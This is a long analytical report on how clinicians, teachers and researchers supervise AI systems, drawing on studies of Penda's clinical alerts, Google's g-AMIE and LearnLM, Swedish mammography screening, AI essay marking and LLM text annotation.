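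- **Personal feedback.** Each officer learned her own rate of unresolved red alerts and how it compared with her colleagues' rates. Many were surprised. A colleague at each clinic gave weekly coaching.

The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to about 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the tool group. In the first month the reductions had been 6% and 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda sped up the software and began coaching at around the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more.

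Visits were longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of the tool group and 4.3% of the comparison group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

One infant in the tool group died during the first month. The system had produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because at that stage red alerts did not always appear on the screen.

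The rate of unresolved alerts is a useful measure of whether officers respond, but a poor one of whether they judge well. An officer could bring it down to zero by obeying every alert. The physicians' ratings show why that would be a mistake:

| Final light for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
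| Green | 21% | 34% |

About a third of the visits that ended with a red light for treatment had no treatment error, so some officers who left the alert unresolved were probably right. A third of the visits that ended with a green light did have a treatment error, so officers need to know that a green light is weak evidence that the treatment is sound. These proportions are rough because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 for treatment).

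### The randomised trial in the same clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger trial at Penda's clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. Officers received no additional incentives to use it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

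Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers because the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool. The trial did not show a benefit to patients, but it did not rule out a modest one. Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

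The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some officers in the group without AI had probably just spent eleven weeks learning from the tool's alerts. In that study, officers with the tool learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

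The most useful result for supervision comes from a review of 1,000 red alerts by a panel of six Kenyan family physicians. The panel judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's decision clinically justified in only 28.4%.

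The panel found 716 decisions unjustified, but officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions the officer had followed some or all of the advice. Many officers may have accepted the easy part of a good recommendation, such as adding a line to the notes, and left out the examination or the test. Counting the alerts that officers acted on would make these cases look like successes.

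Following an alert well can take considerable clinical skill. Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that a yellow alert prompted her to check the heart of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose. The software had flagged a fast heart rate in her notes, but she had to recognise the whoosh she heard through her stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. She finds about half of the software's recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong.

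### Google's simulation: a doctor approves the AI system's work

In the Penda clinics, the patient sees a clinician first. Google tested the opposite order in a simulation with actors as patients. Its system, g-AMIE, interviews the patient by text without giving personal medical advice. It then writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reviews the note and the draft and decides whether to send the message.

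In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 board-certified primary care physicians as overseers, with a median of 12 years' experience and a history of supervising colleagues. Each saw the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side, and could edit the note and the message. If the case wasn't clear enough, the overseer could ask for a follow-up consultation instead of sending the message. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and less experienced doctors conducted the same interviews under the same rules.

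The overseers sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Independent physicians who compared the diagnoses before and after editing judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in 4 scenarios, made it worse in 13 and made no difference in 43. Edits to the human interviewers' diagnoses improved them more often, in 10 to 12 of the 60 scenarios.

The system's diagnoses were already better than the human interviewers', so the overseers had less room to improve them and more room to make them worse. The overseers did correct details that the system had invented. The independent physicians rated the overseers' final decisions as appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases, although these raters may have had different ideas of what the notes were for. Some overseers also said they had wanted to contact the patient directly, which the simulation didn't allow.

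Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. But the review required high mental effort, partly because the system's notes were long, and many edits only shortened them. Shortening notes leaves an overseer less attention for noticing questions the system did not ask, and g-AMIE covered only 64% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed.

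The overseers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had prepared the case. This made the comparison fair, but it also kept them from using what they knew about the AI system, so the simulation can't show how much that knowledge would help.

Some services already use similar arrangements with real patients. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, an optional chat service from the telehealth company Alan that excludes high-risk conversations. A general practitioner has to rate every reply within 15 minutes, can edit replies or take over, and then reviews the whole conversation. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, passes those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Mo depends on a doctor being free at the time. ASHABot has to detect when it can't answer a question, so a confident wrong answer may never reach a nurse-midwife.

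### Sweden: software decides how many radiologists look

Breast screening traditionally relies on two people reading each mammogram. In the German programme, both are radiologists who work independently, and each reads hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

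The Swedish MASAI trial tested the use of software to select which women's images need a second reader. It randomly assigned women in the national breast cancer screening programme to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

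Results for patients have been good. In the interim analysis of 80,033 women that Sánchez describes, radiologists recalled 2.2% of women when they had AI support and 2.0% when they did not, and 1.5% of each group had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that in the later results AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

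The latest analysis covers interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after the first found nothing. They are the best available sign of what screening missed. Their rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the reduction could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to show that the rate was no worse. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

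Women in the trial therefore did at least as well with fewer human readings. But the radiologist who reads alone has a different task. If every examination had either one or two readers, a 44% cut in readings means that about 12% had two. In Norwegian data, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening scored 10 on the version of the software used in MASAI. If the Swedish figures were similar, a radiologist reading the examinations with lower scores would find only about one cancer in every 1,000 examinations, and would know that the software had rated each examination as lower-risk.

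Spotting a cancer after a reassuring score is hard for anyone, because people are more likely to miss targets that are rare. The trial's results suggest that the arrangement as a whole copes with this difficulty. They don't show how often a single reader found a cancer after a reassuring score, or missed one that she would have noticed without the score. Recall rates don't show this either, because a radiologist can recall a woman while agreeing with the software.

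A software update would change the task again. In the Norwegian comparison, the newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers. More women with cancer would then benefit from having two readers, but the single reader would see about half as many cancers as before, so a hospital that installs the update should retest its single readers. The two versions hardly differed on interval cancers, and both gave the top score to only about 45% of them.

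*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result. The software acted as a third reader, and if its score passed a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design protects the radiologists' own judgement from the software's influence but doesn't save the work of a second reader.

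### Utah: review that shrinks in stages

In January 2026, Utah and the company Doctronic announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for routine medicines. Under the announced terms, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system can renew medicines in that class without a doctor approving each one beforehand. Utah may have changed these terms since.

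A fixed number of reviews is easy to understand and enforce. But if doctors find no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, which would mean about 120 dangerous renewals in the next 10,000.

This calculation assumes that the doctors catch every dangerous renewal. In Biro and colleagues' simulation of patient messages, physicians caught only a third of the faulty drafts. If reviewers in a pilot like this did no better, finding no dangerous renewals in 250 cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 3.6%. The case for reducing review therefore depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which the state could measure by planting a few errors among the 250 cases.

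Later spot checks have the same weakness. Suppose a company renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, 1% of them dangerously, and doctors check a random 50. They have about a 60% chance of seeing no dangerous renewal that month, even if they would recognise every one. Spot checks can reveal a sudden drop in quality, but a small, steady problem may go unnoticed for months. Doctors would do better to check unusual cases more often, such as patients whose other medicines have recently changed, and to keep a smaller random sample.

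### Twelve deployments without a described mechanism

Many organisations may have no plan for supervising clinical AI after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system once it was in use. The researchers proposed a six-point checklist covering design through maintenance.

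Yesil, a doctor who runs a health AI company, doesn't name the review. His conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes further than the review's finding. Doctors may meet every month to discuss the software's mistakes even if a study doesn't mention it. The finding is still a concern, because a hospital that wants to copy a published deployment will find no account of how to supervise it.

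Those who write guidance may share the blame. In a separate review, Evans (2026) found no framework that suggested involving health professionals in monitoring decision support software after its release. If guidance doesn't cover their involvement, researchers have little reason to report it and developers little reason to plan for it.

Penda shows that continuing oversight is possible in clinics with modest resources. Its clinical leaders could see the notes, the alerts and the officers' final decisions for more than 8,000 checks a day, and any employee could report a safety concern. The quality team reviewed all twelve reports from the ten-week study to determine whether the AI system had caused the problem, failed to prevent it, or given a warning that nobody followed. The invented clinic could use the same three questions for its drafted replies.

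### What an intervention rate means

Figures for how often supervisors step in are hard to compare across sites because they measure different things. An officer at Penda who follows the AI system changes her own work, whereas a doctor in Google's simulation who follows it leaves the system's work unchanged.

| Setting | What the supervisor did | Rate | How others judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda, 2024 | Changed nothing after the AI system's comments | 62% | No overall verdict |
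| Penda, 2024, harmful advice only | Rejected it completely | 42% | Correct |
| Penda trial, red alerts | Rejected the advice completely | 23% | 28% of all responses to red alerts were justified |
| g-AMIE simulation | Did not send the proposed message | 7% | Half of all decisions were appropriate |

Only the row on harmful advice comes close to a hit rate, because physicians had first established that the advice was wrong. The other rates don't show on their own whether the supervisors were right. A hospital that reports an override rate to its board should also report how many overrides were right and how many wrong outputs got through.

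Setting a target for the rate of unresolved alerts would do harm. Penda used this rate to prompt coaching, which worked partly because most of the red alerts were sound. If a new version of the tool gave worse advice, officers would still score better by following it.

### Competences the cases relied on

All these arrangements depend on abilities that the studies only partly tested.

| Case | What supervisors had to be able to do | What the results leave open |
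|---|---|---|
| Penda | Compare an alert with the patient in the room; carry out the examination or test it calls for; reject advice that doesn't fit local conditions | Whether the same officer follows good alerts and rejects bad ones |
| g-AMIE simulation | Notice what an interview left out; correct a diagnosis without spoiling a good one | The share of known errors that an overseer catches; the value of knowing the system |
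| MASAI | Find a rare cancer alone, after a reassuring score | How each reader responds when the score is wrong |

Subject expertise was the only competence that employers or researchers could judge from a qualification or a record of experience. Penda also taught system knowledge by having colleagues explain the tool's strengths and limits, but nobody compared officers who had learned this with those who hadn't. None of the cases shows whether general AI literacy made a difference.

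Penda already has most of the data it needs to calculate how often each officer rejects unsafe advice and how often she rejects good advice. The family physicians judged both the advice and the officer's response for 1,000 red alerts. Penda would need enough alerts for each officer. It would also need to add seeded errors in a test environment, because only 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate, fewer than one for every officer who had the tool.

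### Does workflow matter more than skill?

Penda's experience is the best argument for putting workflow first. The same officers used the same model throughout, and at first its alerts barely changed what they did. After Penda changed the timing, speed and number of alerts and began coaching, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell by about half. The officers' medical knowledge could not plausibly have improved enough within a few weeks to have that effect. MASAI also supports putting workflow first, since the trial changed who read which images and did not try to select better radiologists.

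Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, argue on similar grounds that researchers should evaluate the model, the interface, its users and the workflow together. A change to the workflow also helps everyone who works there, including new staff, whereas training has to be repeated for each person.

But a good workflow only ensures that supervisors see the advice, not that they judge it well. Penda's software made officers look at red alerts, and physicians still judged most of the officers' responses unjustified. The 2024 officers read the advice they had asked for and followed more than half of the harmful advice at least in part. A smoother workflow might have made that worse, because bad advice is easier to accept when it arrives in three seconds at the right moment.

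Officers also still differed after Penda's changes. By the end of the study, the best tenth left no red alerts unresolved, while those with the highest rates of unresolved alerts had improved at first and then slipped back. They may have been disengaged, as Korom and colleagues suggest, or had good reasons to disagree with the system. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test with known answers.

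A workflow that helps in one centre may not help in another. Baydili and colleagues describe a single-centre trial in which AI support cut the share of stomach tumours that doctors missed from 27.3% to 6.1%. A later trial with 29,514 people in 24 hospitals found no significant increase in the number of tumours detected, and examinations took longer. The trials measured different outcomes, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a hospital can't assume that installing the same software will bring the published benefit.

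The coaching at Penda makes the effects of training and workflow harder to separate, because it involved both. To find out what each contributes, a network of clinics could randomly assign half of its sites to improved alerts, and half of the staff at every site to practise on alerts that are sometimes wrong. It would have to count how often staff reject bad advice as well as how often they follow good advice.

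Until someone does this, a hospital should probably fix the workflow first. Staff can't use their skill on an alert that appears after the patient has left, and a manager can find such problems by watching a few consultations. The hospital should then test whether its staff reject wrong advice, since many probably won't, judging by the Penda figures. If most of them accept the same kind of wrong advice, the hospital can stop the system from giving it, as Penda did when it found alerts recommending tests that its clinics didn't offer.

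## What educational deployments show about supervision

Studies of AI in education record how often teachers change an AI system's output, but rarely how many of its errors they miss. In one classroom trial, experienced teachers approved every message from an AI tutor, and pupils learned at least as much as they did from a human tutor. Checking AI-generated marks may be harder, because the mark can influence the teacher's own judgement.

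### What a supervisor in education has to catch

An AI tutor can get the mathematics right and still teach badly, for instance by giving the answer before the pupil has tried to work it out. It can also miss the reason for a pupil's mistake. Each kind of error calls for a different competence:

| Error | Example | What the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | Gives 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9 | Knowledge of the subject |
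| Bad teaching | Gives the answer away, or explains factors again to a pupil who has confused them with multiples | Experience of how pupils learn the topic; knowledge of how the system should teach it |
| Unfair mark | Takes points off a correct answer with unusual wording | The marking scheme, and practice in applying it consistently |
| Risk to a child | Answers "I'm scared to go home" with the next exercise | Training in child protection, and someone to call |

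Bad teaching seems to be more common than wrong content. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao et al., 2026) analysed 900 conversations with 35 chatbots that university teachers had configured, mostly for students. A language model labelled the failures. In 53.8% of conversations, the chatbot skipped a step that the teacher's instructions required. It gave incorrect content in 10.1% and gave answers away too early in 8.6%. A mathematician who hadn't read the instructions could miss a skipped step, because everything on the screen would be correct.

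The failures also differed between chatbots. One gave answers away in about 54% of its conversations, while another gave too much step-by-step help in 43%. Liu and colleagues then added general instructions to ten of the chatbots and tested them with 200 students. The instructions cut the six most common failures by 65%, but the share of conversations with early answers rose from 6.0% to 9.8%. Although this rise could be due to chance, a supervisor should still check whether a fix has caused a new fault.

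### Qualified teachers who approve every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google and Eedi, an online mathematics platform, ran in five UK secondary schools. The trial tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. The platform offered help when a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong. For 91 pupils this was a pre-written hint, and for the other 74 it was a chat session. The platform randomly assigned each session to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor.

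The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers, and ten had taught for more than ten years. In the supervised sessions, they could approve, edit or replace each draft before the pupil saw it. They were told to revise a draft until they would be satisfied sending it themselves. The paper describes no training in supervision or in LearnLM's typical errors, so the tutors presumably relied on their teaching experience.

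They approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. They changed the other 926 mainly for three reasons:

- **Pacing (44.3%).** LearnLM kept asking pupils to explain answers they had already got right, and the tutors let them move on.
- **Clarity (33.6%).** The tutors made a question more concrete or corrected a detail.
- **Tone (19.5%).** The tutors removed emojis that seemed fake, or greeted a pupil they had helped before.

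Nearly two thirds of the tutors' edits to LearnLM's drafts depended on reading the pupil's mood and patience. All five tutors interviewed said that LearnLM's questioning could exasperate pupils. A mathematician without classroom experience might have approved many of the drafts that the tutors changed.

When the tutors later reviewed the drafts they had changed, they found no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. This figure is a minimum, because they did not review the drafts they had approved unchanged, where any missed errors would be. Even if they had caught only a third of the errors, as the physicians did in Biro and colleagues' simulation, LearnLM would have made only about 15. LearnLM had an easier task than many chatbots, since the platform supplied the correct answer and the likely misconception behind the pupil's mistake.

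One of the five was the wrong common factor in the table above, which the tutor corrected by changing one digit. Most other edits of that size removed an emoji. Both kinds of edit count as minimal in the paper's headline figure, that tutors approved 76.4% of drafts with no or minimal changes. The length of an edit is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

| Pupils who | After a hint | After a human tutor | After supervised LearnLM |
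|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead over human tutors in the last row is 5.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so it is probably real but could be zero. Because no pupils used LearnLM without a supervisor, the trial can't show how much the tutors' edits helped pupils learn, if at all.

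It also provides little evidence about child protection. The tutors looked for harm in LearnLM's drafts, but the paper doesn't report whether any pupil's message suggested trouble at home. LearnLM's instructions were to end the session if a pupil was rude. A distressed child may well be rude, so a supervisor would have to recognise the distress and keep the conversation going.

### AI that advises less experienced tutors

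In Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues' *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), a human tutor writes to the pupil and can click a button to see three replies suggested by an AI system. The tutor can edit them, request others or ignore them. The researchers randomly assigned 783 tutors at an American company to work with or without the tool. The tutors taught 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 who were behind in mathematics.

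Pupils passed the short test for the lesson in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool and in 62% when the tutor didn't. The tool helped weaker tutors most. Pupils whose tutors had low ratings from the company passed in 65% of sessions with the tool and 56% without it. For pupils of the least experienced tutors, the rates were 68% with the tool and 61% without it. Wang and colleagues estimate a gain of 14 percentage points in sessions where tutors used the tool, which implies that tutors who had it used it in about three sessions out of ten.

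These results don't show that novices can supervise AI. If most of the suggestions are good, a weak tutor will improve even if she accepts them uncritically, and the trial didn't measure how often tutors rejected bad ones. Some tutors did notice when suggestions were "too smart" for the pupil's grade, and said in interviews that they had to simplify them. All the tutors were trained to respond to pupils' mistakes, and those with the tool were also trained to use it, so untrained volunteers might do worse.

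The study found no significant gain in end-of-year test scores. It lasted about two months, and pupils often switched between tutors with and without the tool, so it was a weak test of lasting benefits. Wang and colleagues leave open whether novice tutors keep the skills they pick up from the suggestions.

### Who notices when an AI tutor is wrong?

Neither trial included planted errors to test whether tutors would catch them. In *Partnering with AI* (2025), teachers rated 55 of 60 pieces of AI feedback on students' computer programs as accurate and the other five as partly accurate. But they disagreed about whether a hint should reveal a missing calculation. A school that wants supervisors to stop an AI tutor from giving too much away first has to decide how much a hint may reveal.

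One of these teachers said that finding a small error in a student's program might take five minutes, and that AI would do it better. The teacher would presumably still need those five minutes to check whether the AI had found every error.

Schools can't rely on students to report an AI's errors. *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024) describes an AI assistant that answered questions about a video lecture. Two experts found some errors in its answers, but the learners never pointed one out in their messages, probably because the material was new to them. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), an AI tutor accepted a computer science student's wrong answer. The student, who realised this only when the tutor showed model answers, called the mistake "expected". Students in that study usually excused or played down their tutors' mistakes, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence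 that a tutor is accurate.

A school that tests its own teachers with planted errors should include some drafts that are mathematically correct but give the answer away.

### Reviewing conversations afterwards

Supervisors can also read conversations after they have ended. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The tutors, advanced students who also taught tutorials and graded exercises, read anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. Each had to review at least five conversations a week, or at least 480 across the group in twelve weeks, while the assistant had 2,493 interactions with students.

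The tutors found the work repetitive because they kept making the same comments on long, similar conversations. They also didn't know whether their comments had any effect. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first, so the team used them to change the assistant only once, in week nine. Tutors found the work meaningful when they expected it to help future students or learned something they could use in their own teaching.

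In the same week, the researchers changed the interface. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing conversations, for example by length, and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They could also save conversations for later, send a student a message and receive comments on their reviews. These changes made the tutors' work more varied and sociable, but they still doubted that the work mattered.

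Tutors used the filter to find the more stimulating conversations, so they might not notice if an assistant skipped steps in dull ones without saying so. Supervisors who choose what to read should therefore also get some randomly selected conversations.

The tutors also needed an agreed definition of an error, which a better interface couldn't provide. They gave contradictory comments, noticed this themselves and asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues conclude that the teaching team or another responsible body has to decide how the assistant should behave. Without that decision, nobody could calculate a hit rate for these tutors, and the study didn't try to.

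Faas and colleagues also warn that supervisors who learn from a system may become less able to judge it independently. Three of the tutors supervising LearnLM said its drafts had taught them new ways of questioning or explaining. This may have made them better teachers, but also less likely to notice when those methods didn't suit a pupil.

### Can one teacher supervise thirty conversations?

One teacher can't approve every message in thirty simultaneous conversations. After the LearnLM trial, Google and Eedi ran a small role-play in which six tutors handled chats while six others played pupils. A new conversation began every minute until the tutor called for help or left someone waiting for more than a minute. On average, tutors managed 3.5 conversations at once with LearnLM and 2.3 without it.

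Conversations took longer with LearnLM (5.1 minutes instead of 3.9), so the estimated number of sessions per hour rose only from 35 to 41. The role-play measured when tutors stopped coping, but their checking may have become careless before then.

If each tutor handled 3.5 conversations at a time, thirty simultaneous conversations would require about nine tutors. A typical supervised session had about eight turns. If LearnLM wrote half of them, the thirty conversations would together produce a new draft every two and a half seconds.

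A class won't usually need thirty conversations at once. On Eedi, a session started automatically only after a mistake, and 41 sessions an hour is more than one per pupil in a class of thirty. One tutor could therefore serve a class if mistakes were spread evenly over the lesson, but not if the whole class got stuck on the same question.

Otherwise, the school has to let messages go out without approval and have the teacher read a sample. Suppose 3 of 30 conversations in each lesson contain wrong content, about the rate in Liu and colleagues' data, and the teacher reads five at random. She has a 43% chance of seeing at least one of the three. Over ten lessons, she would see about 5 of the 30 faulty conversations. That is probably enough for her to notice a recurring fault and have it repaired, but nobody would correct the other 25 conversations.

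Sampling is much worse at protecting a child in danger. If a pupil writes one worrying message, there is a five in six chance that the teacher won't read that conversation. Software therefore has to screen every message and alert a named adult at once.

It is uncertain whether software can do this reliably for schools. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which more than 50 teams built systems to judge AI tutors' replies. The best scored between 58 and 72 out of 100 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. The newer model that Liu and colleagues used agreed well with human labels (kappa 0.85), but they checked this on only 45 conversations, perhaps five of which contained wrong content. Neither study tested alerts about a child's welfare, so a school should test its alerts with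 invented messages before relying on them.

In Google DeepMind's 2026 trial in Sierra Leone, teachers led the use of the AI tutor. A teacher in the room can notice things that software can't, and may see that a pupil is confused or upset before the pupil types anything.

### How experienced graders check an AI system's marks

The workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* show how hard it is to switch from grading to supervising. Twelve people with grading experience in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each.

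Most of the supervisors began by grading every answer again and comparing their mark with the AI system's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. Yet grading an answer before seeing the AI system's mark is the best protection against being influenced by it, so a school that discourages this to save time loses some of that protection.

The graders then thought of ways to check fewer answers. Some would check answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the system to do worst. Others would look for students who had failed because of a harsh mark. One participant who did this had a better experience than the rest of the group, while another felt bad about taking points away. If supervisors prefer adding points to removing them, overly generous marks will tend to go uncorrected.

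The groups also designed interfaces on paper. Two left out the button for accepting each mark, so that supervisors wouldn't feel they had to grade everything again. Others grouped the answers or displayed the system's confidence. The study didn't test whether any of these designs would help supervisors catch more wrong marks.

### Does the AI system's mark shift the teacher's?

In their Greek experiment, Goulas and colleagues found that teachers corrected a harsh mark less fully if they believed it came from an AI system. According to PsyPost, each teacher graded work in their own subject and had a checklist showing how well the answer met the criteria. The teachers so had the expertise and the evidence to correct the mark.

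Silicon Canals reports that the researchers attribute roughly 73% of the effect to teachers' opinion of the grader's ability. But teachers rated the grader after deciding on the mark, so some may have used the rating to justify a mark they had just let stand.

The experiment compared two labels, so it doesn't show how much seeing a mark affects teachers compared with seeing none. Two registered experiments include teachers who grade without AI. One is Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026). In the other, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, some teachers see an AI mark alone and others see it with a short explanation. Some marks are deliberately wrong, so the results can show whether explanations help teachers reject them.

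Teachers have noticed the influence in practice too. Jisc, which supports UK colleges and universities with technology, ran a pilot of AI marking tools. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) describes "unintentional steering", in which the AI system's feedback influences the educator. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* describes one remedy from the pilot, parallel marking, in which a person and the system mark the same work separately. This protects the teacher's judgement, but the teacher still has to do all the marking. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* reports that supervised AI marking may save no time in the long run.

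AI can still improve feedback. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* describes a randomised trial with 354 students, in which teaching assistants could keep, edit or discard AI-generated comments on essays. Students who received the resulting feedback revised their essays better than those who received feedback from people alone. The teaching assistants agreed with 88% of the system's judgements and corrected 12%. This doesn't show that 88% of the judgements were right, because the system may have influenced the assistants.

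### Which marks should a teacher check?

A teacher who can't re-mark everything has to choose what to check, and the best choice depends on the kind of work. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared AI and human marks on a handwritten university exam worth 20 marks. The two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.97, but the AI system gave 0.68 marks too many on average, and the difference on a single paper could reach about two marks. According to the study, students near grade boundaries are the most affected.

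Checking only students near a grade boundary may save little work. With boundaries at 40, 50, 60 and 70%, as in many British degrees, every score from 6 to 16 out of 20 is within two marks of a boundary. The study recommends that a person review every grade before it becomes official.

Another option is to have several AI models mark the same work and send a teacher the cases where they disagree. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found this method cheap and effective for structured questions with one right answer. For essays and other work that needs an overall judgement, this method was little better than picking cases at random.

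Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in higher education* reports that AI models lowered the marks of strong essays and raised those of weak ones, with a difference of up to 40 marks on a single essay. Checking only the highest and lowest AI marks, as some of the workshop graders proposed, could therefore miss an excellent essay that the system placed in the middle.

In ai@cam's *AI in university assessment*, AI and human markers agreed on the degree band only 35% to 63% of the time. The University of Cambridge adds that the AI systems rewarded length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences. A teacher who knows this can recheck short, plainly written essays that received low marks. Education Week (2026) reports on a study that found bias in AI feedback to students. This kind of unfairness can't be seen in a single essay, but a school could look for it by submitting the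 same essay under different names.

A teacher could mark a random sample of essays before seeing any AI marks. Suppose she marks 20 of 100 essays this way and her marks differ from the AI marks by six points on average. If they differ by only two points on the other 80, where she saw the AI mark first, the AI marks are probably influencing hers, and she should mark more essays blind.

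## Supervising AI in social research and social work

Researchers who use a language model to label texts can rarely find the errors that matter by reading through its labels. A better method is to have experts label a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and then use those labels to correct the result. In social work, the best evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline, where staff compensated for many wrong risk scores, probably because they had their own information about the families.

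### Why wrong labels are hard to see

Social researchers often turn texts into numbers by deciding whether each interview answer, speech or news article belongs to a category. They call this coding or annotation, and use the results to compare groups. Many now leave the labelling to a language model.

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 tenants and 1,000 homeowners about their local council, and a model labels each answer as distrustful or not. In fact, 240 tenants (24%) and 200 homeowners (20%) express distrust. Some do so ironically, tenants more often than homeowners, and the model labels ironic praise such as "marvellous service, as ever" as not distrustful. It finds 180 of the distrustful tenants and 190 of the distrustful homeowners. Although 96.5% of the labels are correct, homeowners appear slightly more distrustful than tenants, at 19% against 18%.

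A supervisor who read 100 of these labels would find three or four mistakes and might reasonably approve the rest. The errors do damage because they are more common in one group. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that random errors mainly weaken the associations researchers observe, while systematic errors push estimates in one direction. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

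Experts can also disagree about what a category means. One may read "they do what they can" as mild distrust and another as sympathy. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where language models disagreed with one another. For texts like these, the supervisor has to decide what the category means before she can call a label wrong.

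### How often wrong labels change the conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, took 37 labelling tasks from published social science research and had 18 language models repeat them with several prompts each. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

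| Model | Found a difference that wasn't there | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (very small) | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o missed and reversed far fewer real differences than the small model, but it produced false differences just as often. Newer models probably do better than GPT-4o, though these figures give little reason to expect false findings to fall as quickly as the other errors.

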